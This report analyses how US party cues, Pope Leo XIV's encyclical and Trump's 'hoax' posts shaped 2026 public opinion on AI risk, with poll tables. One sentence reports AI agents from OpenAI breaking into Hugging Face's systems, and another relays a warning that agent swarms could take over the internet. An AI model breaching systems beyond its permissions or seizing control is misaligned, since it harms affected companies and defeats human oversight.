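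Catholic lobbyists were optimistic about the encyclical's influence on lawmakers. Granado told the National Catholic Register that many policymakers were listening, and the director of the Minnesota Catholic Conference said that legislative staff had asked for a study group on it. Both men have an interest in the church being influential. Two of the federal bills in the same report, on children's online safety and on job losses from AI, had support from both parties months before Leo published the encyclical, so that support is not evidence that he changed anyone's mind.

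### Leo's standing among Republicans

By the time Leo released the encyclical, many Republicans had another reason to distrust him. He had criticised the war with Iran in April, and Trump and Vance had criticised him in return. That month YouGov (2026) measured net favourability, the share with a favourable view minus the share with an unfavourable one. Leo scored +76 among Democrats, −13 among all Republicans and +15 among Catholic Republicans, compared with +71 for Trump in that last group.

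In the same poll, more Republicans agreed than disagreed with each of three statements by Leo in favour of peace and diplomacy. Yet when asked whose side they were on over the war, 66% chose Trump and Vance, and 10% chose Leo. These answers are compatible, because someone can want peace in general and support a particular war. But they suggest that people can broadly agree with a pope's moral statements and still side with their party's leader when they have to choose between the two. Republicans might well agree with Leo that AI should serve humanity, then side with Trump on what the law should require.

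Catholic Republicans liked Leo much more in his first months as pope than they did later. The table shows results from Pew Research Center surveys, the second of which covered 9,750 adults, including 1,848 Catholics.

| Catholics' view of Leo | August 2025 | May 26 to June 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, favourable | 84% | 72% |
| Republicans, unfavourable | 6% | 22% |
| Democrats, favourable | 89% | 84% |
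| Democrats, unfavourable | 2% | 5% |

The timing makes it unlikely that this was a repeat of 2015, with conservative Catholics marking Leo down for a position on AI they disagreed with. The second survey began the day after the encyclical came out, when few people could have read much of it, and the dispute over Iran had been going on for weeks. YouGov had already found lukewarm views of Leo among Catholic Republicans in April.

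There is also no sign that the encyclical made Leo less popular with the public as a whole. Scanlon reports in *Poll* that Leo's net favourability was 54 points higher than Trump's in a poll that ended on June 1, compared with 48 points higher in April. Some of that increase may be due to Trump's ratings, which had suffered from inflation and the war.

The dispute over Iran could still affect how people respond to Leo's views on AI. In Bonomi's experiments, disagreement about abortion made people less receptive to a speaker's advice on trade. Similarly, a Republican who has never thought about AI policy might reject Leo's view of it because they disagree with him about the war. But many Democrats disagree with the church about abortion and like Leo anyway. A disagreement may affect how people judge a speaker on other issues only when they have it in mind.

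Comparing Catholics who like the pope with Catholics who don't is not a reliable way to estimate his influence, because the two groups also differ on matters that have little to do with him. In PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics*, 70% of Catholics with a favourable view of Leo preferred a country of many religions, compared with 53% of those with an unfavourable view. Any difference between them over AI could have the same causes as this one.

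### Leo's words without his name

One survey seems at first to show that Leo is more persuasive on AI than the technology's promoters. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. The sample combined a national survey with larger samples in six states, five of them Republican-leaning. Voters rated statements by five public figures. These are the national results:

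| Source of the statement | What it said | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must use moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US must cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
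| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be our best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

The Institute for Family Studies' survey of Trump voters removed the speakers' names, so respondents did not know that they were agreeing with a pope or a senator. It therefore tested messages rather than cues. This is easy to miss in the institute's summary, because the highlights of *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* report that voters agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo and Senator Hawley than with Andreessen's.

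Even as a test of messages, the survey has limits. Leo asks developers to be moral, which few people would oppose, and agreeing with him doesn't commit anyone to supporting a law. Andreessen makes a sweeping claim about civilisation, and 31% of voters disagreed with it. A more modest argument for AI might have done better, as Altman's did. Hawley's result is more informative because his statement won more agreement than any of the three favourable ones, despite being harsh.

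The institute has taken a side on AI policy by publicly warning against federal preemption, which would block states from making their own AI laws. Toscano and Stone say they tried to word every question neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. But Toscano and Stone chose which statements to test, and different statements could have changed the ranking.

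They also ran a randomised experiment in which they told each voter a Democratic or Republican candidate's position on AI. The experiment did name a party, but it measured how the position affected support for the candidate. A study of cues would need to measure the reverse, how the candidate affects support for the position.

### What pollsters have asked believers about AI

There appears to be no published poll of Catholics or evangelicals on AI risk from after May 2026, and no AI experiment that names the pope as the source of a message. Several polls come close, including one of 1,011 adults that Ipsos conducted in August 2026 for NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026), but it asked about religious uses of AI rather than AI risk. Among people who use AI, 15% had used it to study Scripture and 11% had sought spiritual guidance from it, while nearly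 seven in ten said they never would seek such guidance.

Earlier polls of churchgoers are mostly about what AI will do to their faith. In September 2025, Lifeway Research surveyed 1,200 Protestant churchgoers and found that 67% of those with evangelical beliefs were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 55% of the others (Christianity Daily, *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI’s Impact on Christianity, Study Finds*). Mbah's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* reports similar worries among pastors about how AI interprets the Bible. People who worry that a chatbot will misquote the Bible may have no view on whether it will take jobs or help terrorists.

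The church software company ACS Technologies surveyed Catholics in March 2026, two months before the encyclical. Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) presents the survey as a sign that many Catholics already shared Leo's conviction that AI should serve people and not replace them. If so, the encyclical did not cause their agreement. Concern among the wider public also predated the encyclical. In a poll that Elon University published in September 2025, more than half of American adults expected AI to do more harm than good to basic human capacities, such as empathy and deep thinking, over the next ten years.

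Researchers could test Leo's influence with a simple experiment, showing one of his statements about AI to some people with his name and to others without it, then asking everyone whether they agree and what the law should require. They would have to report the results separately for Catholics, evangelicals and others within each party. Evangelicals would be especially useful to study because the pope leads a different church.

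Even the large Pew Research Center survey included only about 830 Catholic Republicans, too few to reliably detect a backlash of 5 points.

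## What American party leaders have said about AI risk

For years, neither American party had a line on AI for its voters to follow or reject. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe how both parties treated AI between 2017 and 2022 as a new problem they could work on together. The House and the Senate each had an AI caucus. State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, and some won broad support in both Republican and Democratic states. By autumn 2026, President Trump was calling AI fears a hoax by the "Radical Left", and Democrats were winning elections on promises to regulate AI.

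### How a new issue becomes partisan

Jacobson and colleagues name four triggers that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue ends up in. Each policy area, such as insurance or policing, has its own committees, agencies and lobbyists, and often a long-running dispute between the parties. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and traced how AI laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

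| Trigger | What kept the parties together | What divided them |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Secrecy, privacy, unknown risks | Racial bias |
| Policy tool | Telling people that AI is in use | Formal regulation, reporting on race |
| Participants | Academics, industries that AI threatens | Business groups against civil rights groups |
| Policy area | Government's own use of AI | Insurance and consumer protection |

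Idaho's 2019 law covers software that helps courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias and argued for openness instead, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers, who lose business when courts release people without bail, had helped write the bill.

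In Colorado in 2021, insurance associations opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, the state passed a much tougher bill restricting facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour of it, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for it.

In the survey, 76% of Democratic legislators and 70% of Republicans thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. They differed more on remedies, with 67% of Democrats but 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation to lighter approaches. They also differed on autonomous weapons, with 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans saying the risks outweighed the benefits. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part. Only about 43 participants were Democrats, so differences between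 the parties of less than about 18 points could easily be due to chance.

This evidence ends in 2022 and covers only bills that became law. Based on later events, Jacobson and colleagues argue that the opportunity for bipartisan action has since narrowed, but they did not measure this.

A larger survey found the parties moving closer together at first. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. Officials from the two parties also had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, such as more surveillance and misinformation, but they disagreed more about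 specific policies, including rules to make AI systems safe and fair.

The survey shows that a year of heavy news about AI does not necessarily polarise politicians, at least when their national leaders have not yet taken opposing sides. It cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change.

### From Biden's order to the fight over state laws

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. It set standards for safety and security and required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. The order associated AI safety with a Democratic president. Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal it, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

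Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. At an international AI summit in Paris that February, Vice-President Vance said he had not come to discuss AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said. The administration later renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, went further and cast people who worried about AI as partisan opponents. In May 2025 he described a network of "AI doomers", including the company Anthropic, as "committed leftists" and "Trump haters", according to Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opposed Trump before the 2024 election, urging friends to vote for Kamala Harris and comparing Trump to a feudal warlord.

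In October 2025 Amodei tried to shed the label by stressing that Anthropic hired experts from both parties, supported Trump's AI plan and had a $200 million defence contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. Sacks had just accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would burden its smaller competitors. Anthropic had backed a California law on AI transparency, but it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups are exempt.

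Republicans in Congress did not yet share a single position. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill, but senators agreed less than that count suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Many other senators were defending their states' powers or laws to protect children, and may have had no view on whether AI could escape human control.

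Trump signed an order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, after a second attempt in Congress failed. The order called for the national framework mentioned earlier and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the state laws in court.

### Federal action on advanced models in mid-2026

The administration's actions in the summer of 2026 did not match its hands-off message. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's office barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it cut off access for everyone. Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes' warning, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Sacks defended the government the next day. The same month, Trump signed the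 order on access to models that might threaten security.

Members of both parties in Congress were working on bills to give the government stronger powers over AI. In the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order companies to slow, suspend or shut down AI products. In the Senate, the Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reports that the negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe and let companies appeal in federal court.

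Blocking a release is about the strictest form of regulation for AI models. Given the evidence from state legislators, one would have expected few Republicans to be willing to discuss it.

### September 2026: "hoax"

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On September 8, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives by building self-improving AI. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and asked the government to help with international coordination.

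Rahm Emanuel, a prominent Democrat and former White House chief of staff, used the essay against Trump the same day. He compared AI development to driving on a wet road at night without headlights, and suggested that the president had fallen asleep (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026).

Trump responded on September 13 during a visit to Ireland and described people who wanted to slow AI down as a negative force. The next day he wrote several posts on his social network, Truth Social. RedState's *Trump* (2026) reprints three of them. In one, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He began another with "I am the Hoax Buster". In the third, he claimed that the people warning about AI and data centres were the same ones who had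 warned about climate change.

He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In other posts that day, quoted in Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*, he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and had enormous power over AI companies. So he told supporters that the danger was invented and also that he had it under control.

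Trump made a similar case aloud that Monday, when he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an interview at a technology conference. Trump told the audience that robots would not take over, but also that "we have to be careful", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

None of the three reprinted posts mentions Democrats by name, but another post from that week attributes "the AI Hoax" to "the Radical Left Dumocrats" and likens it to "their Global Warming Scam". A September 18 column in the Los Angeles Times, *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning*, quotes the post as recent without giving its date.

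This cue is unusual. In the experiments described earlier, respondents learned that a party or leader supported something. Trump told his followers what he thought of AI fears and also claimed that the other party was behind them, when the best-known warnings were coming from technology executives. A Republican who believed him would have received both an in-party cue and an out-party cue in one sentence, whether or not any Democrat had said anything about AI risk.

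Comparing AI risk to climate change may be an easier way to give the same partisan cue. Republicans have heard their leaders dismiss climate warnings for years, so even those who know nothing about AI can infer which side their party is on.

### How Vance, Sacks and conservative media responded

Vance told reporters on September 14 that he did not think Americans should be "scared of anything". He found it odd that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and suspected a "Trojan horse". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

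On the inference account, the executives' request for regulation should make their warning more believable, because it goes against their companies' interests. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, but he took the oddity of the request as a sign that something was wrong with the warning. Vance's "Trojan horse" and Sacks's "regulatory capture" both imply that the companies expect to profit from the rules, which would explain the request even if AI were not dangerous.

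Sacks, by then a co-chair of Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told CBS News that week that AI fears were "becoming a panic" and that political actors had an incentive to amplify them before an election. He said the companies themselves had to make their products safe, and should step aside if they couldn't. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* also quotes him as wanting to "proceed safely". At a Politico event on September 16, he blamed advocacy campaigns and media coverage for a familiar "fear-mongering playbook". He added that developers should be liable for harm but that the country needed no new regulation, according to Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*.

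Conservative broadcasters repeated the climate comparison within hours, quickly bringing Trump's cue to people who don't read his posts. On his radio show on September 14, Sean Hannity accused former president Barack Obama of urging Democrats to spread fear about AI as they had about global warming. Ben Shapiro made the comparison on his podcast, and Jesse Watters and Laura Ingraham added Covid to it on Fox News. These examples come from *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'* in The National Memo, a liberal outlet that was looking for such remarks, so they don't show how much of conservative media agreed.

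Trump returned to the subject on September 21, calling AI fears "more of a Hoax" than climate change, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). He promised to be careful and said law enforcement could intervene if necessary, but he also said he would "only encourage" AI.

### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

In the same post Trump called AI "SI", short for "Super Intelligence". He had proposed the new name to the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, on the grounds that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. On September 29 he signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites and reports. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that laws, existing regulations and contracts keep the old term for now.

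Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which prints the order, presents the new name as an answer to growing public hostility to AI. That hostility may explain the timing, but Trump had already complained about the word "artificial" at a summit in July 2025 and insisted that he meant it, according to The New Republic's *Trump Explains His Main Issue With AI—and It's Nuts*.

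Researchers already use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a possible future AI that would outperform people at every intellectual task. Coxon accused companies of racing towards this technology. The order applies the name to everything federal law already calls artificial intelligence, including ordinary software. When a politician says "Super Intelligence", listeners may therefore learn more about the speaker's loyalties than about which technology the speaker means.

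Two weeks after dismissing the danger from AI as a hoax, Trump asked companies to guard against it. On the day he signed the order, he also hosted executives including Amodei, Huang, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg at the White House. The companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, monitoring teams, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump schimbă oficial denumirea AI în „Super Intelligence"* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian report that draws on Reuters and CBS.

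### AI in the midterm campaigns

AI featured in several Democratic campaigns for the elections of November 3, 2026. Abdul El-Sayed, who won the Senate race in Michigan for the party, had the most sweeping plan. In October he proposed an independent federal agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown, and he called for a pause in frontier AI development "at an absolute minimum". According to The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*, winning Democrats in Nevada, Texas and Ohio had campaigned heavily against new data centres and promised closer regulation of AI.

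A voter may object to a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills and have no opinion on whether AI could escape human control. Trump encouraged people to connect the two issues by using the same posts to attack critics of data centres and people who feared AI.

The Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. On November 5 Trump posted that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only foolish leaders would turn down the wealth it brought. On a podcast released on November 7, Sacks predicted that Democrats would create a department to approve AI models and use it to censor opinions. He compared this to the government's pressure on social media companies during the pandemic.

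The Democrats' plans for January were less dramatic than Sacks had forecast. Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, describes a proposal by Representative Lori Trahan for independent experts to test leading models, as well as rules on when AI companies are liable for harm. Lieu promised hearings and accused Trump and congressional Republicans of deliberately letting the industry "run wild".

Trump's AI task force met on November 12 to discuss how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks by AI systems. Its members also discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The administration announced no mandatory rules.

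### Divisions within the parties

Some of the best-known Republican critics of Trump's position on AI are otherwise his allies. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced AI systems to government testing before release. In December, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed an "AI bill of rights" for his state and argued that a president's order cannot override state laws.

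The dissent continued after the "hoax" posts. At a conference that week, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, rejected the claim that anyone who wants to slow AI down supports China and urged Americans not to trust anything AI executives said. Cruz and Hawley wanted Congress to take up AI safety, but Johnson did not. At a hearing, Cruz's advice to an industry that thought it was about to destroy the world was "how about, don't", and he opposed the companies' request for an exemption from some antitrust rules so that they could coordinate on safety.

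These Republicans have different complaints. DeSantis was defending the powers of states, and Bannon was attacking the power of technology companies. A Republican voter could find good reasons in their remarks to distrust the industry without hearing that AI might escape human control.

Democrats disagree mostly about how far to go in restricting AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, called for a pause in AI development at the conference where Bannon spoke. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress had opposed it. A year later, Newsom signed the milder transparency law that Anthropic supported.

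Democratic leaders in Congress began cautiously. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, proposed a framework that he hoped would win votes from both parties. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, set up a commission on AI and "the innovation economy", a name that suggests support for companies as much as regulation. Trump's posts made it easier for Democrats to attack him. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona replied that if the only guardrail was a strong and smart president, "we're doomed". But the Los Angeles Times column also cites a Politico report that some Democratic strategists wanted candidates to limit their criticism of AI because they feared angering companies that spend heavily on elections.

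### Clear or mixed cues

Trump's message on AI taking over or destroying humanity has been very clear since September 14, 2026, and his vice-president and the House Speaker have supported it. His cues on most other harms are less clear. He wants more data centres and few new rules, but he has also blocked a company's models, signed an order on dangerous models and persuaded executives to accept outside audits.

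It is uncertain whether Hawley and Bannon make that message less clear to Republican voters. In the experiment described earlier, Republicans followed Trump just as much when they read that other Republican politicians disagreed with him. If the same is true of AI, his view will influence Republican voters more than the number of dissenters suggests.

Democratic leaders tend to favour regulation, but their cues are less unified. No Democrat has Trump's prominence, and the party's proposals range from testing and liability rules to a complete pause. Many Democrats may have learned their party's position mainly from Trump's attacks on the party, or inferred it from his own position.

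### The four triggers in late 2026

How politicians define the problem has changed the most. State legislators could cooperate when AI seemed new and its risks were vague. Trump has now linked fear of AI to climate change, impeachment and the Russia investigation, and Sacks has linked regulation to censorship. Racial bias had a similar effect in the state debates, because the parties already had positions on it. One side, at least, has clearly tied loss of control and extinction to existing partisan disputes. This has not happened with children's safety or job losses, since politicians from both parties still propose laws on them.

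Policy tools fit the framework less well. Democrats such as El-Sayed want the strong government powers that Republicans usually resist, and Sacks attacks them for it. But Thune, Cruz and Moran have all worked with Democrats on powers to block models or shut them down, and Trump's Commerce Department used such a power before Congress had written one. The reason may be national security, for which Republicans often accept a strong federal government.

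The participants in the debate over AI risk have become more partisan, but they don't divide neatly along party lines. Legislators of both parties used to listen to academics on specific AI questions, while Republicans paid more attention to companies than Democrats did. Now several of the leading companies are asking for oversight, and a Republican president accuses them of joining a conspiracy. Nvidia sides with him, so a Republican who usually trusts business has to choose which companies to believe.

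Politicians have not yet settled which policy area AI belongs to. The Senate talks involve the chairman of the Commerce Committee, the Kill Switch Act would give power to the homeland security secretary, and El-Sayed wants a new agency. If Congress treats advanced AI mainly as a security matter, members of both parties may find it easier to vote together than if they debate it alongside data centres and climate policy. From January, Democrats will control the committees and can decide which committee takes up the first bills.

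## How far views on AI risk divide by party

In 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked people every year since then whether they feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. The table shows how many felt more concerned than excited. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

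| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2022 | 38% | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2024 | 51% | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 2026 | 52% | 56% | 49% | +7 |

Concern rose by about the same amount in both parties between 2021 and 2023, so the gap hardly changed. Since then, concern has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans.

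Among all adults, concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, so the change is close to pure sorting. It is harder to call it polarisation, because the parties were 14 points apart on this question in 2021 and only 7 points apart, in the reverse order, in 2026. The 20-point swing since 2023 is much too large to be chance, but the 6-point increase in the gap since 2025 is near the limit of what surveys of a few thousand people can detect.

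Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It has not changed significantly among moderate and conservative Democrats or among moderate and liberal Republicans.

As fewer Republicans felt mainly concerned about AI between 2023 and 2026, the share who felt equally concerned and excited rose from 31% to 40%, while the share who felt more excited than concerned barely changed, from 9% to 10%. Only 9% of Democrats felt more excited in 2026, so the parties now differ mainly in how many people are mostly concerned and how many have mixed feelings.

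Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% to 75%, while the share of Republicans barely changed, going from 70% to 68%. Democrats had been 12 points less likely than Republicans to expect job losses, and were 7 points more likely by 2026.

### Other polls from 2026

Pew's question about concern doesn't mention a particular harm. Other pollsters have asked about more specific worries and policies, and found gaps between the parties ranging from 30 points in one direction to 20 points in the other.

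Three of the polls in the table below come from the second half of September, after President Trump called AI fears a hoax. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports one of them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports another, a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) covers an October poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported by Newsmax, dates from early March.

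The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, is the fullest source on safeguards. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers competition with China. The third September poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), should count for less than the other two because it is a one-page release with no named pollster, although its sample size and weighting closely resemble the AI Policy Institute's.

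The table also includes a University of Wisconsin survey by Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They collected the answers in October 2025 and published the survey in June 2026. Words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own.

| Poll and dates | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | "High risk" of AI increasing economic inequality | 66% | 36% | +30 |
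| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | Federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | +26 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| NBC News, 27 February–3 March | Negative view of AI | 56% | 33% | +23 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing "too fast" | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | +22 |
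| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | Negative impact on employment and jobs over the next 10 years | 66% | 50% | +16 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | "High risk" of human extinction | 40% | 24% | +16 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | +16 |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | "More concerned about the risks" than excited about AI's growth | 61% | 52% | +9 |
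| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | +7 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July | Negative impact on the U.S. over the next 10 years | 41% | 36% | +5 |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 88% | 83% | +5 |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 84% | 83% | +1 |
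| Eom and colleagues, 7–16 October 2025 | AI will be at least "somewhat risky" for society | 85% | 84% | +1 |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | Support for export controls on AI | 61% | 72% | −11 |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | "Extremely" or "very" important that the U.S. leads in AI | 34% | 54% | −20 |

Some of the differences between polls come from how pollsters define a party. Pew and Annenberg count independents who lean toward a party as partisans. A pollster who leaves them out compares more committed Democrats with more committed Republicans, which will tend to produce a larger gap.

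The wording of the questions supports only part of the pattern that appears in the table. The parties seem to agree that AI is risky and that people should keep control of it, but to disagree about how serious the danger is, how fast development should go and how much it matters to stay ahead of China.

### Any risk and serious risk

Eom and colleagues asked how risky AI will be for society and offered five answers. The 85% and 84% in the table include everyone who chose the middle answer, "somewhat risky", or a higher one. Because this threshold is low, a real difference between the parties could go unnoticed.

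For example, suppose that 15 of 100 Democrats think AI's risks are not serious, 32 think they are somewhat serious and 53 think they are very serious. Among 100 Republicans, the numbers are 16, 55 and 29. The gap between the parties is 1 point (85 to 84) if a pollster counts everyone who thinks the risks are at least somewhat serious, but 24 points (53 to 29) if the pollster counts only those who think they are very serious. So the Wisconsin and YouGov results could in principle describe the same public.

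In the October 2025 Wisconsin survey, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the highest two of five levels of risk, so the parties probably agreed about how severe the risk was as well as whether there was one. Four months earlier, Pew had found equal levels of general concern in both parties. The Wisconsin survey is good evidence that there was little partisan gap in 2025, but weak evidence about late 2026.

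Severity does not explain the whole pattern in the October 2026 poll either. ABC News and its partners asked the same people to rate several harms, with the same bar of "high risk" each time, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans varied a lot. Majorities in every party saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and of AI eliminating many jobs. The gap was 13 points on people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans) and 30 points on economic inequality.

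The gap is largest on inequality, perhaps because Democrats and Republicans argued about inequality long before they argued about AI. But ten months earlier, the parties hardly disagreed on a similar question. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, more than four in ten people in each party expected AI to increase income inequality over the next five years. Fox asked about the direction of change and ABC about the level of risk, so it is unclear how much opinion moved.

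Wording matters just as much for extinction. In July 2023, about three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a "high risk" of extinction. Someone can believe that AI could eventually threaten humanity without seeing a high risk, since "could eventually" covers even a remote possibility. A Politico poll from September 2026 used wording between these two, and 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026).

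Party gaps in overall judgements of AI also vary with the answers a poll offers. Annenberg let people say that AI's effects on the country would be equally positive and negative, and about a third of each party chose that answer. The share expecting a negative impact differed by only 5 points between the parties, with a margin of error of about 7 points. In the ABC poll, nearly everyone called AI either good or bad for society, and the party gap was 16 points.

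NBC's question produced a large partisan gap even though about a third of Republicans gave neither a positive nor a negative view. But it measured how people felt about AI, in a poll where they also rated the Democratic Party and Iran. Rating AI alongside them may have made it seem more like a political side to be for or against. People can also dislike AI because they find it annoying or overhyped, without thinking it is dangerous.

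### Human control and safeguards

Agreement on human control is the best-supported part of the pattern, because polls with different methods found it. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports that the parties gave similar answers. The parties also largely agreed on protecting workers.

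The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether they agreed with a series of statements, including ones about an off switch, a limit on smarter-than-human AI, and the risk of losing control of AI. 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. The sample contained only about 340 Republicans, so a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

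These statements were easy to agree with because they mentioned no drawbacks and the pollster didn't define an off switch. One voter might have imagined a plug in a data centre, and another a federal order to close down a popular chatbot. High overall agreement also limits the gap between the parties. If the parties are the same size and 86% of people agree overall, the largest possible gap is 28 points, with everyone in one party and 72% of the other agreeing.

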